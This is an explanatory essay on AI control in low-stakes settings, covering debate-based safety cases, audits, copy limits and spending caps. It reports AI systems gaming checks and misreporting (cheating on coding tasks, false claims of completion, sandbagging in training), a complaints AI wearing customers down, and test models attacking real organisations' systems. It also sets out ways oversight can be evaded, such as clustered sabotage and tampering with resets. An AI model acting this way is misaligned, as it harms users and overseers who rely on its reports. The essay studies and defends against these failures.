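Limiting the error rate to 0.1% in every run would solve the problem, since a run of 1,000 actions could then contain only one error. Continued training doesn't provide such a limit. If the company retrains the agent every 100 actions, the agent can make all five errors before the first retraining. Retraining also corrects only the errors that debate exposes, and after long training, most of the remaining errors are ones the judge misses.

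Errors can cluster even when the agent doesn't plan them. If the judge always overlooks a certain statistical mistake, the agent may make it in every run that uses the relevant method and in no others. Figures that assume errors are independent are therefore too optimistic even for a well-meaning agent.

Auditing whole runs would help find clusters. If 40 of 200 runs are bad, a random sample of ten has about a 90% chance of including at least one bad run. The auditor would still have to recognise the sabotage, and a careful audit of work that replaces a week or two of human labour could take days.

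The calculation also assumes that bad actions in different runs can't add up. If they could, an agent that made one error per run would reach five errors after about five runs. The resets are meant to prevent this, but Buhl and colleagues warn that the model might interfere with the reset itself. Separate copies might also coordinate without any contact, because the same model in the same situation tends to make the same choice.

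Papers are a simpler link between runs. Researchers use them to write the next questions, so a false result can survive a reset that wipes every computer in the datacentre.

### Gaps in the evidence

The largest gap is the exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't giving up substantial reward by holding back in training. For example, a debater that never uses one strong counterargument may seem to have stopped improving when it could still do better. Buhl and colleagues think such a guarantee is easier to define than the absence of a hidden plan, because it concerns performance on a clear objective.

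Nobody knows how to get such a guarantee, but Buhl and colleagues list several ideas. Developers could train another model to predict how much reward untried strategies would bring. They could also freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's results hardly fall, it was probably already playing near its best. Buhl and colleagues expect that developers will also need new ways to examine a network's internal workings. Jang, Falck and colleagues have since shown in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) that models built to resist training can do so by holding back, although simple forms of this are detectable.

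An exploration guarantee is of little use if the judge rewards the wrong answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known developments in science and technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. By design, about half of these judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3% to 57.6%, but hearing a single AI argue for one answer didn't help.

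That is a real improvement, but the judges were still wrong in 42% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Groups using weighted voting reached 65.3% accuracy. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance.

Random mistakes by judges tend to average out in training, so a debater who could push verdicts in a chosen direction would be more worrying. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon or making them longer. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side accused the real culprit.

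Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric would probably have less effect. But training by debate also selects for whatever sways the judge, so their larger figure may be the relevant one.

A paper can also mislead without stating anything false. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method improved a model's scores on twelve tests, and mentions only in an appendix that a thirteenth test found the model less honest than before. A debate about whether the paper contains false claims would find none. Buhl and colleagues think debating the agent's actions while it prepares the paper would reduce this risk somewhat. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows mathematically that a debater can keep winning while it chooses and frames its claims to serve another aim.

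Because of these gaps, Buhl and colleagues concluded that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They hoped that better techniques would make it much stronger, and that developers could combine it with other evidence of alignment.

### Progress on debate

The best evidence since then that debate can improve training comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy eventually fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

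Debate was also more robust than the method without a critic when the researchers instructed the model to misbehave. However, in early experiments the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing long critiques, because the judge favoured them. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer stopped this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated flaws.

An accuracy of 74.7% means about one answer in four was wrong. Most of those errors may reflect hard problems rather than dishonesty, but Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so the errors all count towards ε′. The counting argument needs an error rate hundreds of times lower.

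Theorists have worked on a weakness of debate called the obfuscated argument. A debater can split a false claim into parts so that nobody can tell which part is false. For example, it might claim that a huge number is prime, divide the numbers from 2 to its square root into ten ranges, and claim that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the ten claims must be false. Finding out which could take far too long, and an honest opponent who can't point to the flaw loses.

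The safety case relies on a protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in which the opponent only estimates how likely each claim is to be true. If the opponent doesn't know where the factor is, it can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance. To gain much reward, the first debater must pick a claim and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. It can't do this reliably, because it doesn't know where the factor is either.

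This works only for stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend too heavily on any one part. Suppose each part of an argument is wrong with probability at most *p*. The argument has a stability of *s* if its conclusion is then wrong with probability at most *sp*. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has a stability of 4. A proof with 100 steps, all of them necessary, has a stability of 100. When a debater can't find a stable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

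A 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in its main theorem that came from the original definition of stability. The corrected theorem still allows for an enormous amount of computation. With a stability of 4 and five rounds of debate, an honest debater is guaranteed a reward of only 1/4⁶, or 1/4,096. The opponent's estimates must be accurate enough that a dishonest debater can't gain nearly as much by exploiting them. An error rate of 0.1% requires a precision of about one in 20 million. The theorem's limit on the opponent's computation grows with the square of 20 million, or about 400 trillion. A trained model might need far less than this upper limit, but no theorem shows that it would.

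Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote both the protocol and the safety case, said in an 80,000 Hours interview that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. He also said that nobody could yet prove, even in a simplified setting, that current methods of using models to help supervise themselves will keep working as the models get stronger. Resolution, a research organisation he co-founded, warns that debate is useless if its safe equilibria exist in theory but practical training can't reach them.

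### Extending the argument to high stakes

Buhl and colleagues hope that some of this work will also help in high-stakes settings, where continued training comes too late. They suggest having the model propose many candidate actions and checking them before any takes effect. They also suggest searching for situations where a model would behave badly. A method that finds these situations could supply an exploration guarantee. It could also produce training examples that closely resemble real use, so the shift from training to deployment would be smaller.

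They also think it plausible that judges miss fewer serious errors than trivial ones, in which case the remaining errors would do little harm. This is possible for crude errors, such as deleted data, but seems less likely for a subtle flaw in a safety test, which may be serious because nobody notices it.

Their most direct proposal is to use early systems, under careful low-stakes conditions, to do the alignment research that later high-stakes systems will need. It therefore matters whether alignment research is itself low-stakes.

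### Can a company correct its research errors in time?

Buhl, Pfau and Irving, who co-wrote the safety case, later joined Bowkis in arguing that automated alignment research could end in catastrophe even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Their concern is the overall judgement of whether the next model is safe. Researchers must decide what each experiment shows about a model's behaviour in real use, and then combine many uncertain results. People are often wrong about such questions and have no known correct answers to check their conclusions against.

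Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to find than human ones. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent setting up a secret test of a model's honesty might give the file a name that reveals its purpose, so that the model knows it is being tested.

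Current models make many errors on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible task in 29% of samples. Many such failures are still fairly easy to catch, so these results don't show that errors will go unnoticed.

A conclusion drawn from several sound papers can also be wrong. Suppose ten papers all find a new model safe, and each has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If they all rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and would all miss the fault if it were false, the chance is at least 5%. Papers by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions.

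Other sciences have similar problems but usually correct themselves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, but they gave up the idea because of later experiments and theory. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, argues that alignment research may lack safe ways to learn from its mistakes. Developers can test a money-making AI with a pretend trading account and then a real one, but they can't test whether a superintelligent AI is aligned by releasing it and seeing whether a catastrophe follows.

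By Christiano's definition, AI research inside a company is high-stakes if the company acts on a false result before anyone corrects it. A well-behaved agent could keep the loss small by withdrawing its false finding, but only if the company hadn't yet released the model. The resets make this harder because the next copy of the agent doesn't remember the finding and will re-examine it only if somebody asks.

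However, some alignment research is easier to check. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most optimistic about work that people can test by experiment or with formal methods such as mathematical proof. He suggests doing a lot of this work first and using it to help automate the conceptual research that is harder to judge.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) supports the first part of that plan. The study used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce known faults, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. People had chosen in advance the tests used to judge each fix. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one. The research team excluded the 2.4% of cases in which they detected cheating, but undetected cheating could remain in the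 results. The results also depend on whether the tests measure what matters.

Companies should classify research by how they will use the result, not by where the agent works. If an agent proposes a faster way to store data and is wrong, the program slows down or fails, and engineers can restore the old version. If another agent in the same datacentre, under the same checks, wrongly reports that a new model is safe to release, the company may find out only from what the model does after release. The company therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on the agent before releasing the model.

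## How can a setting judged low-stakes turn out otherwise?

A company can have good reasons to classify a task as low-stakes and still be wrong. Small harms may add up without anyone noticing. The company may run more copies of the AI or replace it with a more capable one. The company's description of the environment may also be false. In each case, the company keeps using a protocol that doesn't limit the damage as intended.

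### Small harms that add up

In the 2021 post that defined low stakes, Christiano warned that low-stakes decisions could still be very risky in total. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Even there, AI could do great harm if people couldn't understand the pieces.

His earlier essay *What failure looks like* (2019) explains how this might happen. Trial and error is good at improving anything that people can measure quickly, such as the number of reported crimes, but much worse at improving what they care about, such as the actual number of crimes. AI widens this gap because it can try far more strategies. Christiano expected people to correct the measures for a while, until the system became too complicated for them to keep doing so. There might never be a moment when most people agreed that something had gone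 wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a time.

Suppose 4,000 customers a month report a real fault, and a company trains its AI to reduce the number of open complaints. The AI learns wording that makes customers slightly more likely to give up. If the number who persist falls by 2% each month, after a year about 860 customers a month give up, each losing, say, $30. The manager sees open complaints fall by more than a fifth, and an auditor who reads any single reply finds it polite and accurate.

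This setting still meets the definition of low stakes, because no reply costs anyone more than $30. But the judge scores each lost customer as a success, so retraining doesn't reduce these losses, which belong to the ρε′T term in the regret bound.

User ratings can similarly fail to reveal harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had Claude classify 1.5 million of its conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, it found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 like this. In separate feedback data, users gave higher ratings than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for this and related harms, so training on such ratings could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues expect repeated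 instances to compound, but they couldn't measure this because they studied conversations one at a time.

Kulveit and colleagues applied a similar argument to whole societies in 2025, under the name "gradual disempowerment". *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises their scenario, in which AI takes over more and more of the work and decisions in the economy, culture and government, and institutions slowly stop serving human interests. Although a firm can easily reverse a decision to replace one clerk with an AI, a society that has replaced nearly all its clerks, managers and officials may not be able to go back.

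Critics have challenged both accounts. The economist Robin Hanson replied to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, using research on how people manage agents, such as employees, whose work they can't fully observe. He thought it plausible that losses from imperfect agents grow roughly in proportion to the value of what the agents do, so people would still gain overall from better ones. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational and still find only modest losses. Hanson compared the situation to a rich twelve-year-old who needs someone to manage a fortune, and doubted that a smarter manager would leave the child worse off. This is a good argument against assuming that ability alone makes an agent harmful, but it is less reassuring if the child chooses managers by how happy their reports make him.

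*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the 2025 paper, makes a different objection, that the most convincing versions of the scenario either need misaligned AI or leave a few people with most of the power. Otherwise, people would still own capital after they stopped earning wages, and governments could tax whatever the AIs earned. The notes add that a gradual harm gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help. The notes do treat one case as serious, in which AI is mildly misaligned but doesn't seek power.

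Jedlička objects that the 2025 scenario includes only feedback that makes the harm worse. People have often organised against technologies or changed how they used them. Such responses make a smooth decline less likely, but Jedlička expects that conflict over AI could itself cause sudden disruption.

Having time to respond is probably the best defence against accumulation, but it helps only if someone measures the right thing. The company in the example had a year, and could have phoned 300 customers each quarter to ask whether their problem had been solved. At ten minutes a call, each round would have taken 50 hours. The first round would have found about 18 people who had given up, and the fourth about 65. The company should keep the results out of the AI's training, or the AI may learn to get customers to answer favourably whether or not their problems were solved.

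### More copies and faster work

Accumulation can happen with a single AI, but running more copies also increases ρk, the damage a fault can do before anyone corrects it. Suppose one agent makes 50 decisions before a correction, with $100 at stake in each, so ρk is $5,000. If the company runs a hundred copies with the same fault and takes just as long to correct it, ρk rises to $500,000.

| | One agent | A hundred copies |
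| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions before a correction (k) | 50 | 5,000 |
| Most damage before a correction (ρk) | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Total decisions (T) | 1 million | 100 million |
| Christiano's bound on the loss (ρk√T) | $5 million | $5 billion |
| Bound as a share of the total at stake | 5% | 50% |

If each copy also works ten times as fast, ρk rises to $5 million.

The share in the last row depends on which bound the company uses. The tighter rate for convex losses, √(kT), gives a share of about 0.7% in both columns, so by that measure a larger operation is no riskier relative to its size. But the company could still lose $500,000 before its first correction, and it may not have a hundred times as much money to cover the loss.

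A hundredfold increase is also too high an estimate if people notice the fault sooner when there are more copies. Suppose people need to see 500 decisions to notice it and then one day to fix it. A single agent that makes 50 decisions a day makes 550 before the correction. A hundred copies make the first 500 decisions in about two and a half hours and another 5,000 during the repair, so k grows only tenfold. This requires the company to audit more decisions each day as it adds copies.

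The calculation assumes that the copies share their faults, and there is some evidence that they do. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small model bet on the answers to questions about common misconceptions. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70, where 0 would mean no correlation and 1 would mean that they always erred together. If *r* is this correlation, *N* copies are worth

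*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters. Ten copies are therefore worth about 1.4, and so are a hundred. Using models from different families raised the value of ten forecasters only to about 2.2. Most of the tests used small models, and questions about popular misconceptions may exaggerate the overlap, so the figure for a modern agent could be quite different.

Shared faults also change when the losses come. Suppose each of a hundred agents has a 1% chance of a serious fault on any given day. If the faults are independent, about one agent fails per day, and the company can learn from these small failures. If the agents share every fault, all hundred fail together on about one day in 100. The average loss is the same, but the company gets no small failures to learn from. Christiano had a related worry in 2019, that a society good at correcting small failures might get no medium-sized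 warning before a large one.

Using different models can provide some protection, but *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that even these often share training data and design. Companies also have reason to use a single model, which is cheaper to maintain and easier to predict.

People may also take longer to correct each fault as the work grows. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026, the company was producing simulated tasks for training its models faster than it could vet them. Automated checks flagged suspicious tasks, but a person had to decide each case, and reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed the flags as false alarms. A company that adds copies without adding reviewers can therefore increase k in two ways, through the extra copies and through slower correction.

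### A wrong description of the environment

An environment is easier to check than a model's intentions, but people still have to check it. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models entered real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open and neither company noticed. The models ran without the usual safeguards because the tests were meant to measure what they could do. Anthropic said that omitting them is safe only if the test is properly contained.

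Anthropic had been checking these tests much as a company would check low-stakes work. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards. The earliest incident dates from January, and Anthropic found it in August. The first search, in July, covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered an outside organisation's systems. A random audit of 3,000 of those runs would have had only a 12% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic would have needed to audit about 55,000 runs to have a 95% chance.

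In July, Anthropic considered the incidents more an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed. By 9 September, it had changed its mind and identified two forms of misalignment. The models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they were willing to risk harm to complete a task. Claude Mythos 5 worried the company most. When researchers reran parts of its test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what it had done.

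A false description of a setting can cause errors in monitoring as well as in the model's behavior. One of Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written statements that nothing was real.

The best reply is that this kind of error is preventable. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. It now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every test, monitor runs in real time and tell the model what it may and may not do. It would rather they tell the model not to use the internet than say there is no internet. This makes sense because the instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

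Operators can also include their own uncertainty when they estimate ρ. Suppose a run can do at most $100 of damage if the test environment is sealed and $1 million if it isn't. If the operator is 99% sure of the seal, the expected damage from the worst behaviour is about $10,100, not $100. A second barrier that independently fails 1% of the time reduces this to about $200. If both barriers depend on the same settings file, the second adds very little protection.

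### A stronger model with the same permissions

Anthropic began these tests in February 2025, when it gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a set of 40 challenges. An accidental internet connection would probably have mattered much less then, because the model could do less with it. In July 2026, the company acknowledged that a test with only fictional targets may appear to be low-risk, and said that developers need to rethink such risks as AI improves. An agent that starts without access to anything sensitive can still be dangerous if it is good enough at finding a way to get that access.

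Giving the same ordinary permissions to a stronger model can also raise ρ. A weak model with access to a company's email might send a customer a confusing message, while a stronger one might persuade a supplier to change a contract.

A stronger model may also need fewer bad actions to do the same harm. In the earlier example of a research agent with an error rate of 0.5%, 56% of runs contained the five bad actions needed for sabotage. If a weaker model with the same error rate needed ten, only about 3% of its runs would contain that many.

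Newer models may also behave better, which could offset their greater ability. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

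In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the newest of three models had stopped its attack after realising that its target was real. When researchers later reran that test from various points, the model usually continued the attack, so Anthropic now thinks the stop may have been luck.

A new model may raise the stakes even if it behaves better than the old one. If harmful actions fall from 80% of runs to 30% but each can do ten times as much damage, expected harm nearly quadruples. Stakes in Christiano's sense rise tenfold, because they depend on the worst output the model could give. A company should therefore treat a low-stakes classification as valid only for the model it assessed.

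### What the safeguards cost

Companies can allow for these changes by adding rules that still limit the harm when an estimate is wrong. The figures below are again for an invented company whose AI takes 10,000 actions a month.

Delaying irreversible steps gives people a chance to cancel them. If the company takes 80 irreversible actions a month and delaying each one by a day costs $5, the delays cost $400 a month. Someone also has to review each action during that day, which adds $1,600 a month at $20 per review. Some actions can't wait, such as blocking a stolen payment card, so the company needs another safeguard for those.

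A limit on copies keeps ρk within what the company can afford. If it can lose $100,000 before a correction, and each copy makes 50 decisions in that time with $100 at stake in each, it can run

$100,000 / ($100 × 50) = 20 copies.

Under the limit, a company that wanted a hundred copies would give up 80% of the output. It could recover all of that output by correcting faults five times as fast, so the limit also gives it a reason to invest in faster correction.

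Spending caps limit the loss even if nobody notices the fault. The cap has to cover all the copies together, because a $1,000 daily limit on each of a hundred copies still allows $100,000 a day. But a shared cap can delay valid payments. If the company sets it at $20,000 a day and customers have valid claims for $50,000 in one day after a product recall, $30,000 of these would have to wait for a person. A faulty copy could also use up the whole cap and block the others. Spending caps also don't prevent harms that don't involve money, such as the disclosure of private messages.

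A company can set a date on which its judgement that a task is low-stakes expires. It could reassess each type of task every three months, and also whenever it changes the model, the model's permissions or the number of copies. If nobody finishes the review in time, a person must again approve each of the AI's actions. Fixed dates help because gradual changes may never seem large enough to justify a review. The main burden is staff time, though a late review also interrupts work. If each review takes 40 hours, four a year take 160 hours for each type of task.

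Anthropic's experience with its training tasks suggests that such reviews can be disruptive but worthwhile. In April 2026, before it discovered the incidents, the company froze changes to these tasks for about a month and required every repaired one to pass a new review. It found problems in more than 10% of them. After the July incidents, it also paused its higher-risk training tasks for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August. The company was looking for faults in the tasks rather than changes in their stakes, but a thorough reclassification would involve much of the same work.

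A company can check a few dangerous actions more strictly and keep looser rules for the rest of a job. If 100 of the 10,000 actions are dangerous, having a person approve each of them costs $2,000 a month, while approving every action would cost $200,000. But the dangerous actions are hard to recognise, and a filter that misses 5% of them lets five through each month without approval. It is safer to list the harmless actions and send everything else to a person. If the list omits 3% of the 9,900 harmless actions, this adds 297 reviews a month, or $5,940. The total of $7,940 is still 96% less than the cost of approving everything.

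A list of single actions can't catch harm that the AI splits into harmless-looking pieces, such as a thousand $20 refunds to the same person. To catch this, the company needs a shared spending cap or a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions.

This approach also saves little when most of a job looks dangerous. Anthropic doesn't use its ordinary action-by-action monitors in cybersecurity tests, because the task is to attack computers and the monitors would raise too many alarms. After the incidents, it built a narrower monitor that allows simulated attacks inside the test environment but looks for attempts to leave it and for unexpected internet access. When this monitor raises an alarm, it blocks the action, ends the test and alerts a person.
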